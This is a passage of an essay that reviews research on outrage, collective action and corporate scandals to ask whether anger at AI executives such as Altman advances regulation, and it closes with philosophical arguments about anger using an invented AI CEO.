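Anger and protest would also be correlated if protesting made people angry. Many "behavior" measures ask what people have already done, such as how many petitions they signed last year, so the action came before the anger that the researchers recorded.

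Van Zomeren and colleagues argued that this was not a serious problem. If protest also caused a lot of anger, surveys taken at a single moment would show a stronger link than experiments that make people feel wronged and then measure their response. The two links were almost identical (0.36 and 0.37). That is reassuring, but not conclusive. Experiments measure reactions minutes after a provocation, while surveys measure opinions that people may have held for years, so the results could match by coincidence.

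The later causal evidence is thin. Only nine of the 259 samples on injustice in the 2021 supplement allowed a causal reading. Their average correlation was 0.29, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had tested the model's causal claims by following people over time.

In two small experiments, with 71 and 101 people, *Emotional Consequences of Collective Action Participation* (2011) found that taking part in collective action made people feel angrier at the other side, more contemptuous of it, and better about themselves. The anger and contempt, but not feeling better about themselves, accounted for their willingness to act again. Anger may therefore matter as much for sustaining a campaign as for starting one.

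### Anger and contempt

Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, drew on research suggesting that people get angry with someone they still expect to change. Contempt often develops when earlier anger got no result, when people have little control over the offender, and when they see the behaviour as part of the offender's character. People who feel contempt distance themselves from the offender and don't want to reconcile. The researchers therefore expected anger to go with ordinary protest and contempt to go with actions that break society's rules.

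They ran three surveys. In the first, in January 2008, 332 students in the German state of Hesse, which had introduced tuition fees, rated how likely they were to take actions that other students had already taken. After allowing for contempt and other factors, each extra point of anger on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.38 of a point more willingness to take part in demonstrations, meetings and similar activities, and 0.23 of a point more willingness to block buildings and highways. Anger had no link to violence. Contempt predicted only violence, and the coefficient was tiny (0.02), partly because hardly any students were willing to throw stones or set fires.

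The second survey covered 157 Muslim students at Aligarh Muslim University in India. Students who felt more contempt about the disadvantages Muslims face sympathized more with the reasons some Muslim groups use violence and were less supportive of government policies meant to help Muslims. Students' anger did not predict either attitude.

In the third, 466 British Muslims recruited through Facebook answered questions about British foreign policy. Anger strongly predicted willingness to sign petitions, attend peaceful rallies and lobby a member of Parliament. It also predicted more favorable attitudes to violence against Western military targets, but not against civilians. Contempt predicted more favorable attitudes to both kinds of violence and was not linked to peaceful protest. People who felt more contempt were also somewhat less likely to say they would vote, but this result fell just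 short of statistical significance.

The evidence better supports the claim that anger's link to action weakened as the action became more extreme, while contempt's link appeared mainly for the most extreme actions. The popular version of the finding, that anger goes with lawful action and contempt with disruptive action, is too simple, because in Germany blockades were associated with anger.

The surveys have other limits. All three collected data at only one point in time, and two measured contempt with a single question. The German questionnaire also asked students how furious they were about the fees, but how much they disdained the people who advocated them. The contrast it found between anger and contempt may therefore be partly between opposing a policy and despising its supporters, which is almost exactly the choice facing critics of AI executives.

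Later results are mixed. *The Emotional Route Towards (Non)normative Behavior* (Broekhuis, 2016), a student thesis based on 150 Dutch citizens, found that group emotions helped explain the paths to radicalization it examined. But in some other data, anger predicts radical as well as moderate action, and contempt adds no predictive power. Violence is also generally harder to predict. In the 2021 supplement, injustice correlated at 0.29 with measures that included violence and at 0.37 with those that did not.

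The result about voting and policy may be more practical for critics of AI companies. Passing regulation takes people who will call a legislator and accept compromise. If contempt makes people give up on the political system, "he is a sociopath" is a worse slogan for a bill than "he lied about the clause", even if the contempt never leads anyone to violence. The surveys cannot explain an individual attack such as the one on Altman's home.

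The kind of action people take may also depend on whether they think they can win. German students who thought they could win were more willing to protest peacefully and slightly less willing to consider violence. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people turn to extreme tactics when they have nothing to lose. But in 2021, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues found that people who justified radical action after a court ruling had more faith in their group.

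People also protest without expecting to win. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* surveyed 852 protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey. They were motivated by outrage at state repression, identification with the movement, a sense of moral obligation and a belief that protest could build the movement, more than by a belief that it would achieve its political goals. A campaign against a founder whom nobody can fire might attract people for similar reasons, as long as it builds a lasting organization.

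### The argument over online outrage

In their 2018 paper "The Upside of Outrage", the psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued that moral psychologists, who tend to study the immediate effects of outrage on the people involved, had judged it too harshly. They noted that researchers who study relations between groups had found benefits.

*Psychologists claim outrage is getting a bad rap* (Singal, 2018) quotes the psychologists' main examples. Women who read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs became angrier than women who read something else, and their anger predicted both whether they intended to join action for equal pay and whether they took part. In research on an ongoing conflict, outrage predicted more support for nonviolent peacemaking policies than hope did. When people reinterpreted a situation to feel less upset, they became less interested in political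 action.

Spring also worried about who gets told to calm down. She said that people can use appeals to empathy to suppress outrage, which does particular damage when the angry people belong to a marginalized group, according to Penn State's *Does putting the brakes on outrage bottle up social change?*

Brady and Crockett replied in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?* that effective action requires both motivation and tactics that serve people's goals. They argued that anger makes people worse at weighing risks and long-term consequences, and quicker to blame others and explain conduct by character. If so, anger at an executive could strengthen the belief that his character is the problem, which would produce more anger.

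Their other objection is that social media makes outrage very easy to express. Outrage once helped a group see which wrongs most deserved its attention, but it can't do that if everything provokes it. In their example, from October 2018, President Trump called Stormy Daniels "Horseface" in a tweet, and the insult drew considerable public outrage while 245 migrant children were still separated from their parents.

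This is Aronoff's complaint about Altman applied to another case, and it has the same weakness. The example shows people paying attention to something trivial, but not that they would otherwise have been helping the children. Some may have been angry about both.

Brady and Crockett argue more convincingly that online outrage silences some people or drives them off social media. Online fury at the casting of Leslie Jones in a *Ghostbusters* film forced her off Twitter. They also cite a survey in which 27 percent of American adults had held back from posting something after seeing others harassed, and 13 percent had left a social media service. The outrage that remains then comes disproportionately from people with less to fear. Brady and Crockett do not deny that outrage can be useful, but they want researchers to check whether people who post about a march later attend it.

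Singal, who sided mostly with the skeptics, compared outrage to the appetite for rich food, an appetite that kept people alive when food was scarce but now makes many people ill.

### A million posts about petitions

Stefan Leach and three colleagues came close to running the test that Brady and Crockett wanted. Dolan (2025) reports in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* that they collected more than 1.2 million English-language posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. Software scored each post for moral outrage, language about getting things done, group words such as "we" and "us", and words about helping others. The researchers averaged the scores for each petition and compared the averages with likes, reposts and signatures.

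Angrier posts got more likes and reposts, but the petitions they linked to did not get more signatures. Sharing did bring in signatures, so outrage helped indirectly. But among petitions shared equally often, those with angrier posts had slightly fewer signatures, which roughly canceled the benefit. The other three kinds of language did not make posts spread, but petitions whose posts used them had more signatures.

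Posts that expressed belonging ("we") and efficacy ("we act now") tended to have more signatures, while posts that expressed grievance tended to get attention. This pattern fits the social identity model surprisingly well.

The study can't establish that angry wording discouraged anyone from signing. Angry posts may be more common on divisive subjects, where fewer people would sign anyway, and many people reach a petition by email or through Change.org itself. Signing also takes very little effort, so the result may not hold for strikes or marches. Leach said he would not want readers to conclude that outrage lacks value. It could still be decisive for a cause nobody has heard of, but criticism of Altman already gets public attention. Critics who have that attention probably need to offer people a group to join and something for it to do.

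### Does expressing outrage replace action?

Leach suggested that condemning an injustice may be satisfying enough to make further action feel unnecessary. Rothschild and Keefer had found some support for that idea in 2017, in five studies of outrage at companies over worker exploitation and environmental damage. People who felt guiltier were angrier at the companies and more eager to punish them. Expressing outrage reduced their guilt and restored their sense of being good people. When they could affirm their own morality in an unrelated way, the guilt produced less outrage.

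Relief from guilt doesn't necessarily stop people from acting, though. In these studies, people who felt guilty wanted companies punished more. People whose anger has a selfish motive can still vote for a good law.

*Upon The Moral Pedestal*, a doctoral thesis (Webb, 2025), has a similar starting point but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that feeling virtuous can help people act because those who feel virtuous also feel capable. In two British studies, with 503 and 453 participants, outrage made people think better of their own morals. This was associated with a stronger belief that their own contribution would matter, which was in turn associated with stronger intentions to act.

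Feeling virtuous could plausibly make people more or less likely to act. Someone might think "I have done my part" or "I am the kind of person who does something", and which they think may depend on whether there is an obvious next step. Webb's participants reported intentions, which overstate action, while Leach's petitions had real signatures but no information about what the signers felt. A study that could settle the question would observe people expressing outrage and then count what they do over the following weeks.

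### Sympathy for the offender

Outrage also affects onlookers. In 2018 Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed 3,377 people racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts along with angry replies, and asked what they thought of one person who had replied. People thought less of someone for the same reply when many others had said similar things. The critic then seemed less like someone standing up for a principle and more like a bully, because the crowd made people feel sorry for the offender.

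Even if each person's reply is fair, the replies together could look cruel. Cameron accepted that piling on can reflect badly on the people who do it, but told Penn State that it had sometimes led to positive change over time.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a billionaire. The offenders in the experiments had written an offensive post, and a crowd can do much more harm to an ordinary person than to the head of a company with lawyers and a press office. But executives can attract sympathy too. Altman was the victim of an attack on his home, and he responded to it and to the New Yorker article in the same blog post. Critics who had nothing to do with the violence then had to make their case against someone who had recently been attacked.

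### Outrage in defense of the existing order

Most of this research concerns people who want change. Jost and colleagues (2017), in *Missing in (Collective) Action*, point out that other people are motivated to defend the way things are, which affects both whether they feel outrage and whom they direct it at. Needs for certainty, security and belonging strengthen this motivation. Someone who finds the current system reassuring may be angry at people protesting against a powerful executive rather than at the executive.

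Anger at AI executives will therefore mobilize some people against the critics. Thiel used two critics of powerful industries as examples in his remark about the Antichrist, and employees or investors whose plans depend on a company have more concrete reasons to resent an attack on its chief. OpenAI's staff acted together against the board that had fired Altman.

A named target may make this worse, since admirers of a popular founder can take an attack on him personally, while few people feel strongly about a rule on safety audits. None of the surveys or experiments above tested this directly, because they compared angry people with calmer ones, rather than anger at a chief executive with anger at the rules that leave him in charge.

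## Does blaming a person weaken support for regulation?

Political scientists have come closer than psychologists to testing whether anger at wrongdoers leads to support for new rules. Pepper Culpepper of Oxford, Taeku Lee of Harvard and several colleagues have for years given people news articles about corporate scandals and then asked them what the law should do. Readers usually want somewhat stricter regulation afterwards. It is less clear whether blaming a person rather than a company makes a difference, because most of the articles blamed a company, and the results were contradictory for the one scandal with a famous individual culprit, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

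### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. About 17,500 of them returned later that spring for an experiment in which each read one article adapted from real news coverage. Some read about the ordinary business of a company that wasn't a bank, such as the American retailer Office Depot. Others read one of five articles about a scandal at a big bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers.

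The five articles described the same scandal but differed in what they added. One attributed the scandal to *regulatory capture*, meaning that banks had grown too close to the officials who were supposed to control them, partly because people move between senior jobs in government and banks. All participants then rated six statements about bank regulation, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 5.

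| What the article contained | Rise in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| The scandal alone | 0.10 |
| The scandal and comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
| The scandal and comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| The scandal and one victim's experience | 0.11 |
| The scandal and regulatory capture | 0.12 |

The differences between the five are small enough to be chance. The effects are modest, at 13 to 17 percent of a standard deviation, which would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion past roughly another 5 to 7 percent of people. Lee told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that he had strongly expected the victim's story to do best, partly because he had worked as an organizer before becoming a political scientist. It did about as well as the plain account.

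The article on regulatory capture gave a structural explanation and the plain one gave none, yet they had almost the same effect. So readers did not need a lesson about the system before they wanted stricter rules, and the lesson did not put them off. That is some evidence against the idea that a story about wrongdoing distracts people from regulation. But the wrongdoer in all five articles was a bank, and none of them centered on its chief executive. (Another article in the experiment praised the bank's chief executive, and it had no clear effect on support for regulation.)

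The scale also mixes support for punishing individuals with support for structural reform. One of its six statements was that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail time, while others concerned bonuses, tax loopholes and officials who go to work for the banks they regulated. Someone who read the article and became more supportive only of jail time would still have scored higher on support for regulation.

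The scandal articles clearly raised support in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Between August and October 2020, the researchers repeated the regulatory capture article with different banks and scandals. The effect across all six countries was about half as large (0.06), and it appeared in Australia, France and the United Kingdom. Switzerland was the only country with no clear effect either time. The Swiss also trusted big banks more than people in the other countries did, which the researchers think left less hostility for a scandal to activate.

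### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained private information about as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) describes an experiment that used this scandal, with 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In March 2023 the participants answered questions about technology policy. Ten days later, in a second survey, they read an article about either the scandal or an ordinary retailer.

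The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 of a point on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. People on the left and the right reacted similarly. The share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent among centrists and conservatives after they read the article, and from 53 to 63 percent among progressives. These before-and-after percentages cover only people who read the article, so some of the increase may have happened anyway.

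Readers also said the issue mattered more to them personally, by 0.44 points. That may be as important as the change in opinion, since politicians can safely ignore a view that voters hold but don't care about. Overall, readers became more willing to protest, sign petitions or contact a representative about technology companies, although the increase was clear only in Germany and the United States. These were stated intentions, and in earlier research on protest, people took less action than their intentions predicted.

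### What the anger explains

The article raised readers' anger by 1.58 points on average. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler concluded that it changed readers' support for regulation almost entirely by making them angrier.

The researchers found that the article raised anger by 1.58 points. They then estimated that people wanted 0.144 of a point more regulation for each extra point of anger, after allowing for which article they had read. Multiplying the two gives about 0.23 of a point, which was more than 99 percent of the article's total effect on support for regulation.

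The first number is solid because the study assigned articles to readers at random. The second is weaker because it did not randomly assign anger. A reader who already thought privacy was sacred would probably become angrier than others and also want more regulation, even if anger had no effect on support for regulation. Readers also learned facts from the article, and those who learned more might be both angrier and more convinced that the law was inadequate. The calculation would then attribute some of the effect of those facts to anger.

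Culpepper and colleagues' own results hint at this. In a further analysis, the article did not change the views of people who neither disliked big technology companies beforehand nor learned anything from it. They did rule out the possibility that scandals only stir up people who are already angry. Readers who had been calm about technology companies changed their views more (0.316) than those who had been angry (0.125).

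The article also mentioned that Facebook's parent company had escaped legal liability, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced readers. Reading that a company did wrong without legal consequences gives people a reason to support changing the law, as well as a reason to be angry.

The researchers also told the European Union, which funded their work, that anger mediated the effect of the bank scandals, according to CORDIS's *Banks, Popular Backlash, and the Post-Crisis Politics of Financial Regulation*. The main text of *Banklash* does not include a test of this, and neither project compared anger at a company with anger at the person who runs it.

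### Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, valued at more than $32 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took customers' money and used it in his own trading firm, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. A year later a federal court convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. He had been the second-largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in the 2022 elections.

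Before FTX went bankrupt, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler had already collected Americans' political views, and research assistants were watching the news for a scandal big enough to study. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, they surveyed 2,036 of the same people. Two-thirds could pick out the FTX scandal from a list of five events, and the researchers compared their views on cryptocurrency regulation with those of people who could not. In March and April 2023, they also ran an experiment in which 968 other Americans read an article about either FTX or Office Depot.

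| | Panel survey | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Those who knew of the scandal and those who did not | Readers of the FTX article and readers of the Office Depot article |
| Democrats' support for regulation | Higher by 0.19 among those who knew | No change |
| Republicans' support for regulation | Lower by 0.21 among those who knew | Higher by 0.23 |

Average support for regulation rose slightly in both studies, but among different groups. The researchers had predicted that the article would raise support among members of both parties.

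Their explanation starts with where people got their news. They counted words about morality and regulation in two months of coverage and found that the Wall Street Journal and Fox News wrote far more about morality, while the New York Times and MSNBC wrote more about regulation. The outlets' audiences explained the scandal much as the outlets did. In March 2023, 41 percent of Republicans said the moral failings of individual executives had caused it, compared with 18 percent of Democrats. Fourteen percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation. Among the strongest Republicans, up to 47 percent blamed individual morals.

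Everyone in the experiment who read about FTX read the same article, with no newspaper named. It described Bankman-Fried's "secret" back door for diverting clients' money and the unclear rules that had made the fraud easier. The point about unclear rules may have been new to many Republicans. Democrats' views may not have changed because they already strongly favored regulation, averaging 4.18 out of 5 before reading anything, compared with 3.78 for Republicans. Or Democrats may have already heard the argument about regulation in the news. That is probably not the whole explanation, because only Republicans' views changed even among people who did not know about FTX.

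### Did blame follow party?

The FTX surveys don't prove that blaming a person weakens support for regulation. Republicans were more likely to blame individual morals, and Republicans who knew about the scandal wanted less regulation than those who didn't. But their opinion of regulation could have shaped whom they blamed, since people who already oppose regulation have a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't call for any.

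People's explanations of the FTX scandal also varied with where they got their news. Among right-leaning people who learned about FTX from left-leaning outlets, 35 percent blamed individual morals and 26 percent blamed a lack of regulation. Among those who learned about it from right-leaning outlets, 59 percent blamed individual morals and 12 percent blamed a lack of regulation. The news may have changed how some conservatives explained the scandal, although conservatives who follow left-leaning outlets probably differed from other conservatives to begin with. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) reports that 42 percent of Democrats who heard about FTX from a left-leaning source blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 31 percent of all Democrats.

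Nobody has yet shown that a person's explanation of the scandal affects which laws they want. The surveys included too few people who got their news from the other side to test this, so they can't establish that thinking of Bankman-Fried as a crook made anyone less interested in rules for cryptocurrency.

The experiment is more useful on this point. Its article presented a villain and described his fraud in detail, but also explained how the rules had failed. It still raised support for regulation among Republicans, the group most inclined to blame his character. No version of the article covered the villain alone, so we don't know how they would have reacted to that.

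The FTX case also differs from most accusations against AI executives. Prosecutors convicted Bankman-Fried under existing laws, so a reasonable person could conclude that the law had worked. A critic who says that Altman canceled a safety commitment or misled his staff about a review is describing conduct that may be legal. If it is legal, nobody can argue that existing law will deal with it.

### The same scandal with different culprits

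An earlier Australian experiment comes closer to comparing a culprit with a system. In 2018 a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, revealed that Australian banks had charged customers fees for services they never provided. In December Culpepper and Lee, in *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, divided 1,200 Australians into five groups of about 240. Three groups read articles:

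- one about the victims of Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, which ended with a call to break up the big banks;
- one about the weakness of ASIC, the financial regulator, which ended with a call for tougher action, including jail;
- one that combined shorter versions of both and concluded that banks had captured the system, for which both major parties were to blame.

Culpepper and Lee expected the victims' article to have the greatest effect and the combined article the least, because its two halves might cancel each other out. Instead, the combined article raised support for regulation, but only among people who identified with no party, a quarter of the sample. The other two articles had no significant effect on support.

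All three articles made people much angrier. The victims' article and the one about the captured system each raised anger by about one point on a five-point scale, and by about the same amount for supporters of each party. If anger were enough to increase support for regulation, the victims' article should have increased it too. This casts doubt on the claim that anger explained almost everything in the Facebook study. Anger may have helped there because the article also gave people a reason to think the rules were too weak.

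The result about people without a party is based on roughly 300 people, about 60 in each group, and they had read the evidence from both of the other articles. When Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested a similar article in 2020 with far more people, it did no better than a plain account of a scandal. The Australian finding is therefore a reason to repeat the comparison, but not to believe that systemic stories work best.

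None of these experiments varied whether an article blamed a chief executive. Researchers could test this for AI using the 2019 Microsoft episode. One group would read about Altman's conduct, another about the lack of outside approval, and a third about both. All three groups would then say whether they supported mandatory outside review.

### When a villain reaches more people

A story with a villain may do more good overall because more people react to it, even if it is worse at persuading people to support a law.

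Suppose two newspapers each have 1,000 readers. One runs a story about a dishonest chief executive that angers 300 readers, and 40 percent of them, or 120 people, come to want regulation. The other explains how competition and weak laws produced the same harm. Its story angers only 150 readers, but 70 percent of them, or 105 people, come to want regulation. The story about the executive produces more supporters of regulation even though it persuades a smaller share of the readers it angers. If it persuaded less than 35 percent of them, it would produce fewer.

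This leaves out readers who turn against regulation because of the villain story. If 20 people who supported a law decide that the problem was one crook and that firing him would be enough, the villain story's net gain drops from 120 to 100, which is less than the other story's gain. Aronoff's complaint about the attention to Altman makes sense in a case like this, but not if the villain story persuades many people and loses few.

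The FTX experiment suggests a third kind of story, which blames a person and also explains the gap in the rules. If it angered 300 readers and persuaded half of them, it would produce 150 supporters, more than either of the other two.

The real numbers are unknown and would differ between audiences. In Leach's study of petitions, angrier posts spread further but did not bring in more signatures overall, so the extra reach of a villain story may add little support. In the Australian experiment, the article about the captured system made people about as angry as the one about victims, so the hypothetical gap between 300 and 150 may overstate the advantage of villain stories.

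### Individual remedies and systemic ones

Behavioral scientists have had a similar debate about remedies. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, distinguish two ways of tackling problems such as obesity or climate change. The *i-frame* treats the problem as one of individual behavior, to be addressed by helping people make better choices. The *s-frame* treats it as a problem with the system, to be addressed by changing the laws, taxes and other conditions under which people choose. They argue that researchers who work on individual behavior should consider how their work affects the chances of changing the system.

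An individual remedy may crowd out a systemic one by using up attention or making people feel that enough is being done. Werfel (2017) found that people who had completed a checklist about saving energy became less supportive of higher carbon taxes. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) reported that support for systemic policies could fall when an individual remedy appeared alongside them.

*Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, reports five experiments on climate, personal finance and health. Some people saw examples of individual remedies and others saw systemic ones. Those who saw individual remedies later proposed more of them, held individuals more responsible and rated systemic policies as less effective. The researchers attribute this to limited attention, which amounts to a general version of the claim that blaming individuals distracts from reform. But the experiments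 compared the two groups with each other, so the systemic examples may have caused some of the gap by raising people's interest in systemic policies.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for the effect in Iran and Australia and did not find it. In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies, in mixes ranging from eight individual and two systemic to the reverse. In the second, about 620 Australians saw only individual energy policies, saw only systemic ones, or took a science quiz instead. People who had seen mostly or only individual remedies supported systemic policies as much as the others did. They also saw little conflict between the two kinds.

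Earlier results are also mixed. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Sparkman and others in which recalling their own environmentally friendly actions reduced people's support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when they thought about how those actions fitted their values. Crowding out probably happens in some conditions, but nobody has established which ones.

This research may also not apply to AI executives. The "individual" in it is an ordinary citizen who is supposed to recycle or eat less. Chater and Loewenstein's *The Clever Corporate Sleight of Hand* criticizes the idea, which they say corporations have encouraged, that the public is to blame for society's problems. People who blame Altman or Zuckerberg have already rejected that idea.

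The closest parallel is the demand that a company fire its chief executive. Like the energy checklist, a dismissal could make people feel that the problem is being solved, and Tang and Gray thought people were more satisfied with Valeant's punishment after it fired its chief executive. If OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman again and he did not return, public pressure for regulation might ease somewhat. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a company had replaced its chief executive and then asking all of them about the same bill, but the crowding-out experiments so far have been about policies for ordinary people.

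### Scandals and laws over two centuries

Opinions expressed in surveys may never affect the law. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, studied the law directly, using a record of corporate scandals and regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They counted how often each country's leading newspaper used the terms "scandal" and "regulator" each year, then read the articles to find real cases, such as false accounts or frauds on investors, with help from local experts and sources in 18 languages.

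They found more than 2,000 episodes of scandal, most often in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Together, the 26 countries averaged 4.2 episodes of scandal and 2.4 of regulation a year before 1970, and 33.1 and 14.7 from 1970 to 2015.

Scandals tended to come before regulation, as one would expect if public anger produces laws, but regulation also tended to come before more scandals. In *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, Hail and colleagues describe a cycle of scandals and bursts of regulation, and they doubt that regulation has served the public well.

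Other explanations are possible. A new rule can turn conduct that nobody would have reported before into a scandal. Countries with growing stock markets and a busy financial press would also have more scandals and more laws. The record can't show whether laws arrive sooner when one person takes the blame, because it counts episodes and doesn't track how newspapers explained them. It does suggest that a law passed after a scandal doesn't always prevent another, whoever was blamed.

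### Billionaire Backlash

Culpepper and Lee are more hopeful in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). They argue that companies usually get their way on regulation because the subject is technical and few voters pay attention. A scandal gives many people the same information and the same anger at once, so politicians who side with the company then have something to lose. But the scandal only creates an opportunity. Someone with a proposal ready, whom they call a *policy entrepreneur*, must still push it through.

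Their main American example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. In April 2010, while Senate Republicans were blocking the bill, Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which employees had privately called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". The opposition collapsed within days, although, according to Prospect, nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill's substance.

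Levin made individual executives answer for the emails, but the bill covered the whole industry and existed before he called them. Other successes in the book follow a similar order. The European Union was already debating its data protection law when Edward Snowden's leaks saved it in 2013, and a property developer already had a privacy proposal in California when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. If this is how scandals lead to laws, critics who campaign against an AI executive without a bill ready may win a lot of attention that doesn't lead to a law.

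The book also covers failures. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming since the late 1970s, while the company stressed how uncertain the science was. Years later, Culpepper and Lee gave people an article about this, and it raised support for climate regulation in Britain, France and Germany, but in the United States only among Democrats. They argue that climate change had become an "easy" issue for Americans, one on which people already know what their side thinks. Scandals change more minds on "hard" issues, on which few people have firm opinions.

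Cryptocurrency was a hard issue, since more than 70 percent of people told the researchers that they knew little about it. The FTX scandal still did not lead to a rush of regulation. Culpepper told Grossmann that right-leaning and left-leaning media had given Americans different stories about the cause. His explanation is plausible and fits the surveys, but it means the theory needs a second condition to explain a case that should have been a success. With so few scandals to study, it is fairly easy to find a reason for each failure afterwards.

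The project's results also raise doubts about how closely laws follow public opinion. Swiss readers were the only ones who did not react to the bank scandals in either round of the experiment, but CORDIS lists Switzerland, the United States and the United Kingdom as the countries that reformed bank regulation most. Swiss reform must have depended heavily on something other than public opinion, such as pressure from officials, other governments or the crisis itself.

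Lee conceded to Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might be small, and said the book is about what scandals can do rather than what they usually do. Congress also weakened Dodd-Frank in 2018 by exempting more banks from parts of it, including Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023.

Reviewers disagreed about how far to trust the book's optimism. The Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper works, quotes a Financial Times review that praised the hopeful ending as a "singular achievement". Cairncross, in *Corporations Behaving Badly*, thought the book "does not always hang comfortably together". Prospect's reviewer noted that the book's most convincing examples were all at least ten years old, and wondered whether people still agree enough about the news for a scandal to work this way.

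Culpepper thinks AI may bring scandals bigger than any in the book. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026), he says that people want regulation and guardrails for AI while the elite want to "let it rip". AI resembles the hard issues in the book because it is technical and many people have not settled on an opinion. But FTX shows that a culprit's party ties can divide people even on a hard issue. Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024, so many Republicans may read a scandal about him as an attack on their side, and many Democrats may want him punished regardless of the effect on the law. A scandal about a company without a famous leader might divide people less, but would probably attract fewer readers.

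The political scientist Dave Karpf sees a more basic obstacle. In a mostly favorable review, he argues that billionaires own so much of the media that they can now interfere with the news that scandals depend on. His examples include Musk, who bought Twitter, and Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook. Each would therefore control one of the main places where people might read about a scandal at his own AI company.

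## Is moral anger a good motive in politics?

Surveys and experiments can test whether anger raises support for a law, but not whether people ought to be angry. Some philosophers think anger is a bad response to a wrong even when it gets results, and others defend it even when it backfires.

An invented case makes their arguments easier to compare. Suppose Dana Reed, who runs an AI company, promises the public that independent testers will have 60 days with every new model before release. A rival then launches a strong model, and Reed releases hers after nine days of testing. The company edits the web page containing the promise without announcing the change. As far as anyone knows, the release hurts nobody. Maya, an employee who works with the testers, had repeated the promise to friends who were worried about AI, and she and several million strangers are furious.

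### Payback and status

The Roman Stoic Seneca would have told Maya to get rid of her anger completely. Followers of Aristotle thought moderate anger was useful, but Seneca denied that anger could stay moderate, because a mind that plunges into it can't stop partway. He still wanted people to deal with wrongdoers. According to Love of All Wisdom's *Nussbaum's revised view of anger* (2019), he compared the right attitude to a doctor's when curing a patient.

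The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum once found this too cold. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) she asked whether we would want that response from someone whose father had been murdered. She recalled Elie Wiesel's story about the first American soldier he saw when the army liberated his concentration camp. The soldier looked around and began to curse loudly, and Wiesel, then a boy, felt that humanity had come back.

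By the time she wrote *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Nussbaum had moved much closer to Seneca. Her main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Being angry at someone includes wishing that they would suffer for what they did.
2. A person who wishes this thinks the suffering will either make up for the wrong or lower the wrongdoer's status.
3. Suffering does not make up for a wrong, since it doesn't restore what the victim lost.
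4. Suffering can lower the wrongdoer's status, but it is a moral mistake to care so much about who ranks above whom.
5. Anger is therefore either confused or morally objectionable.

In a review of *Anger and Forgiveness*, Thomason quotes Nussbaum calling the hope in step 3 "magical thinking" and the concern with status "narcissistic". According to University of Chicago Magazine, Nussbaum sees the same craving for payback in American public life, for example in the long sentences courts gave low-level drug offenders.

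She makes one exception for *transition anger*, in which a person thinks "How outrageous! Something must be done about this" and turns at once to preventing the next wrong. One of her examples is Martin Luther King's 1963 speech in Washington, which compared America's treatment of its black citizens to a bad check. Someone holding a bad check wants the money, and humiliating the person who wrote it wouldn't help. Thomason doubts whether this state is really anger.

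Nussbaum would not object to Maya's first shock at the nine days. She would object if Maya then hoped that Reed would lose her fortune and her friends, because Reed's misery would not give the testers back the 51 days they lost. She could support fining or removing Reed if the aim was to prevent another broken promise. A law requiring 60 days of outside testing would suit transition anger well, since it would bind whoever ran the company. This puts her close to the critics who want less talk about executives' characters.

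In *Would Politics Be Better Off Without Anger?*, a review of Nussbaum's book in The Nation, the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan reports that Nussbaum thinks people who claim to be angry "at the system" are almost always angry at other people. If Nussbaum is right, a critic who says he is angry about the race between AI companies is probably angry at Reed and her rivals, and is describing that anger in a more respectable way. Srinivasan thinks modern people can be angry at a structure, and Hao's complaint about the AI companies may be an example of this.

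Srinivasan also objects to step 4. When a man rapes a woman, part of the wrong is an insult to her dignity, and undoing the insult may mean he loses some of his standing. Nussbaum answers that reversing people's positions "just substitutes one inequality for another."

Reed's standing matters for a more ordinary reason, which is that officials and customers make decisions based on what she tells them. After the nine days, they should trust her less. Critics who damage her reputation for keeping promises may only be correcting a mistaken belief about her, and people can want that correction without caring about status.

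### Do angry people want payback?

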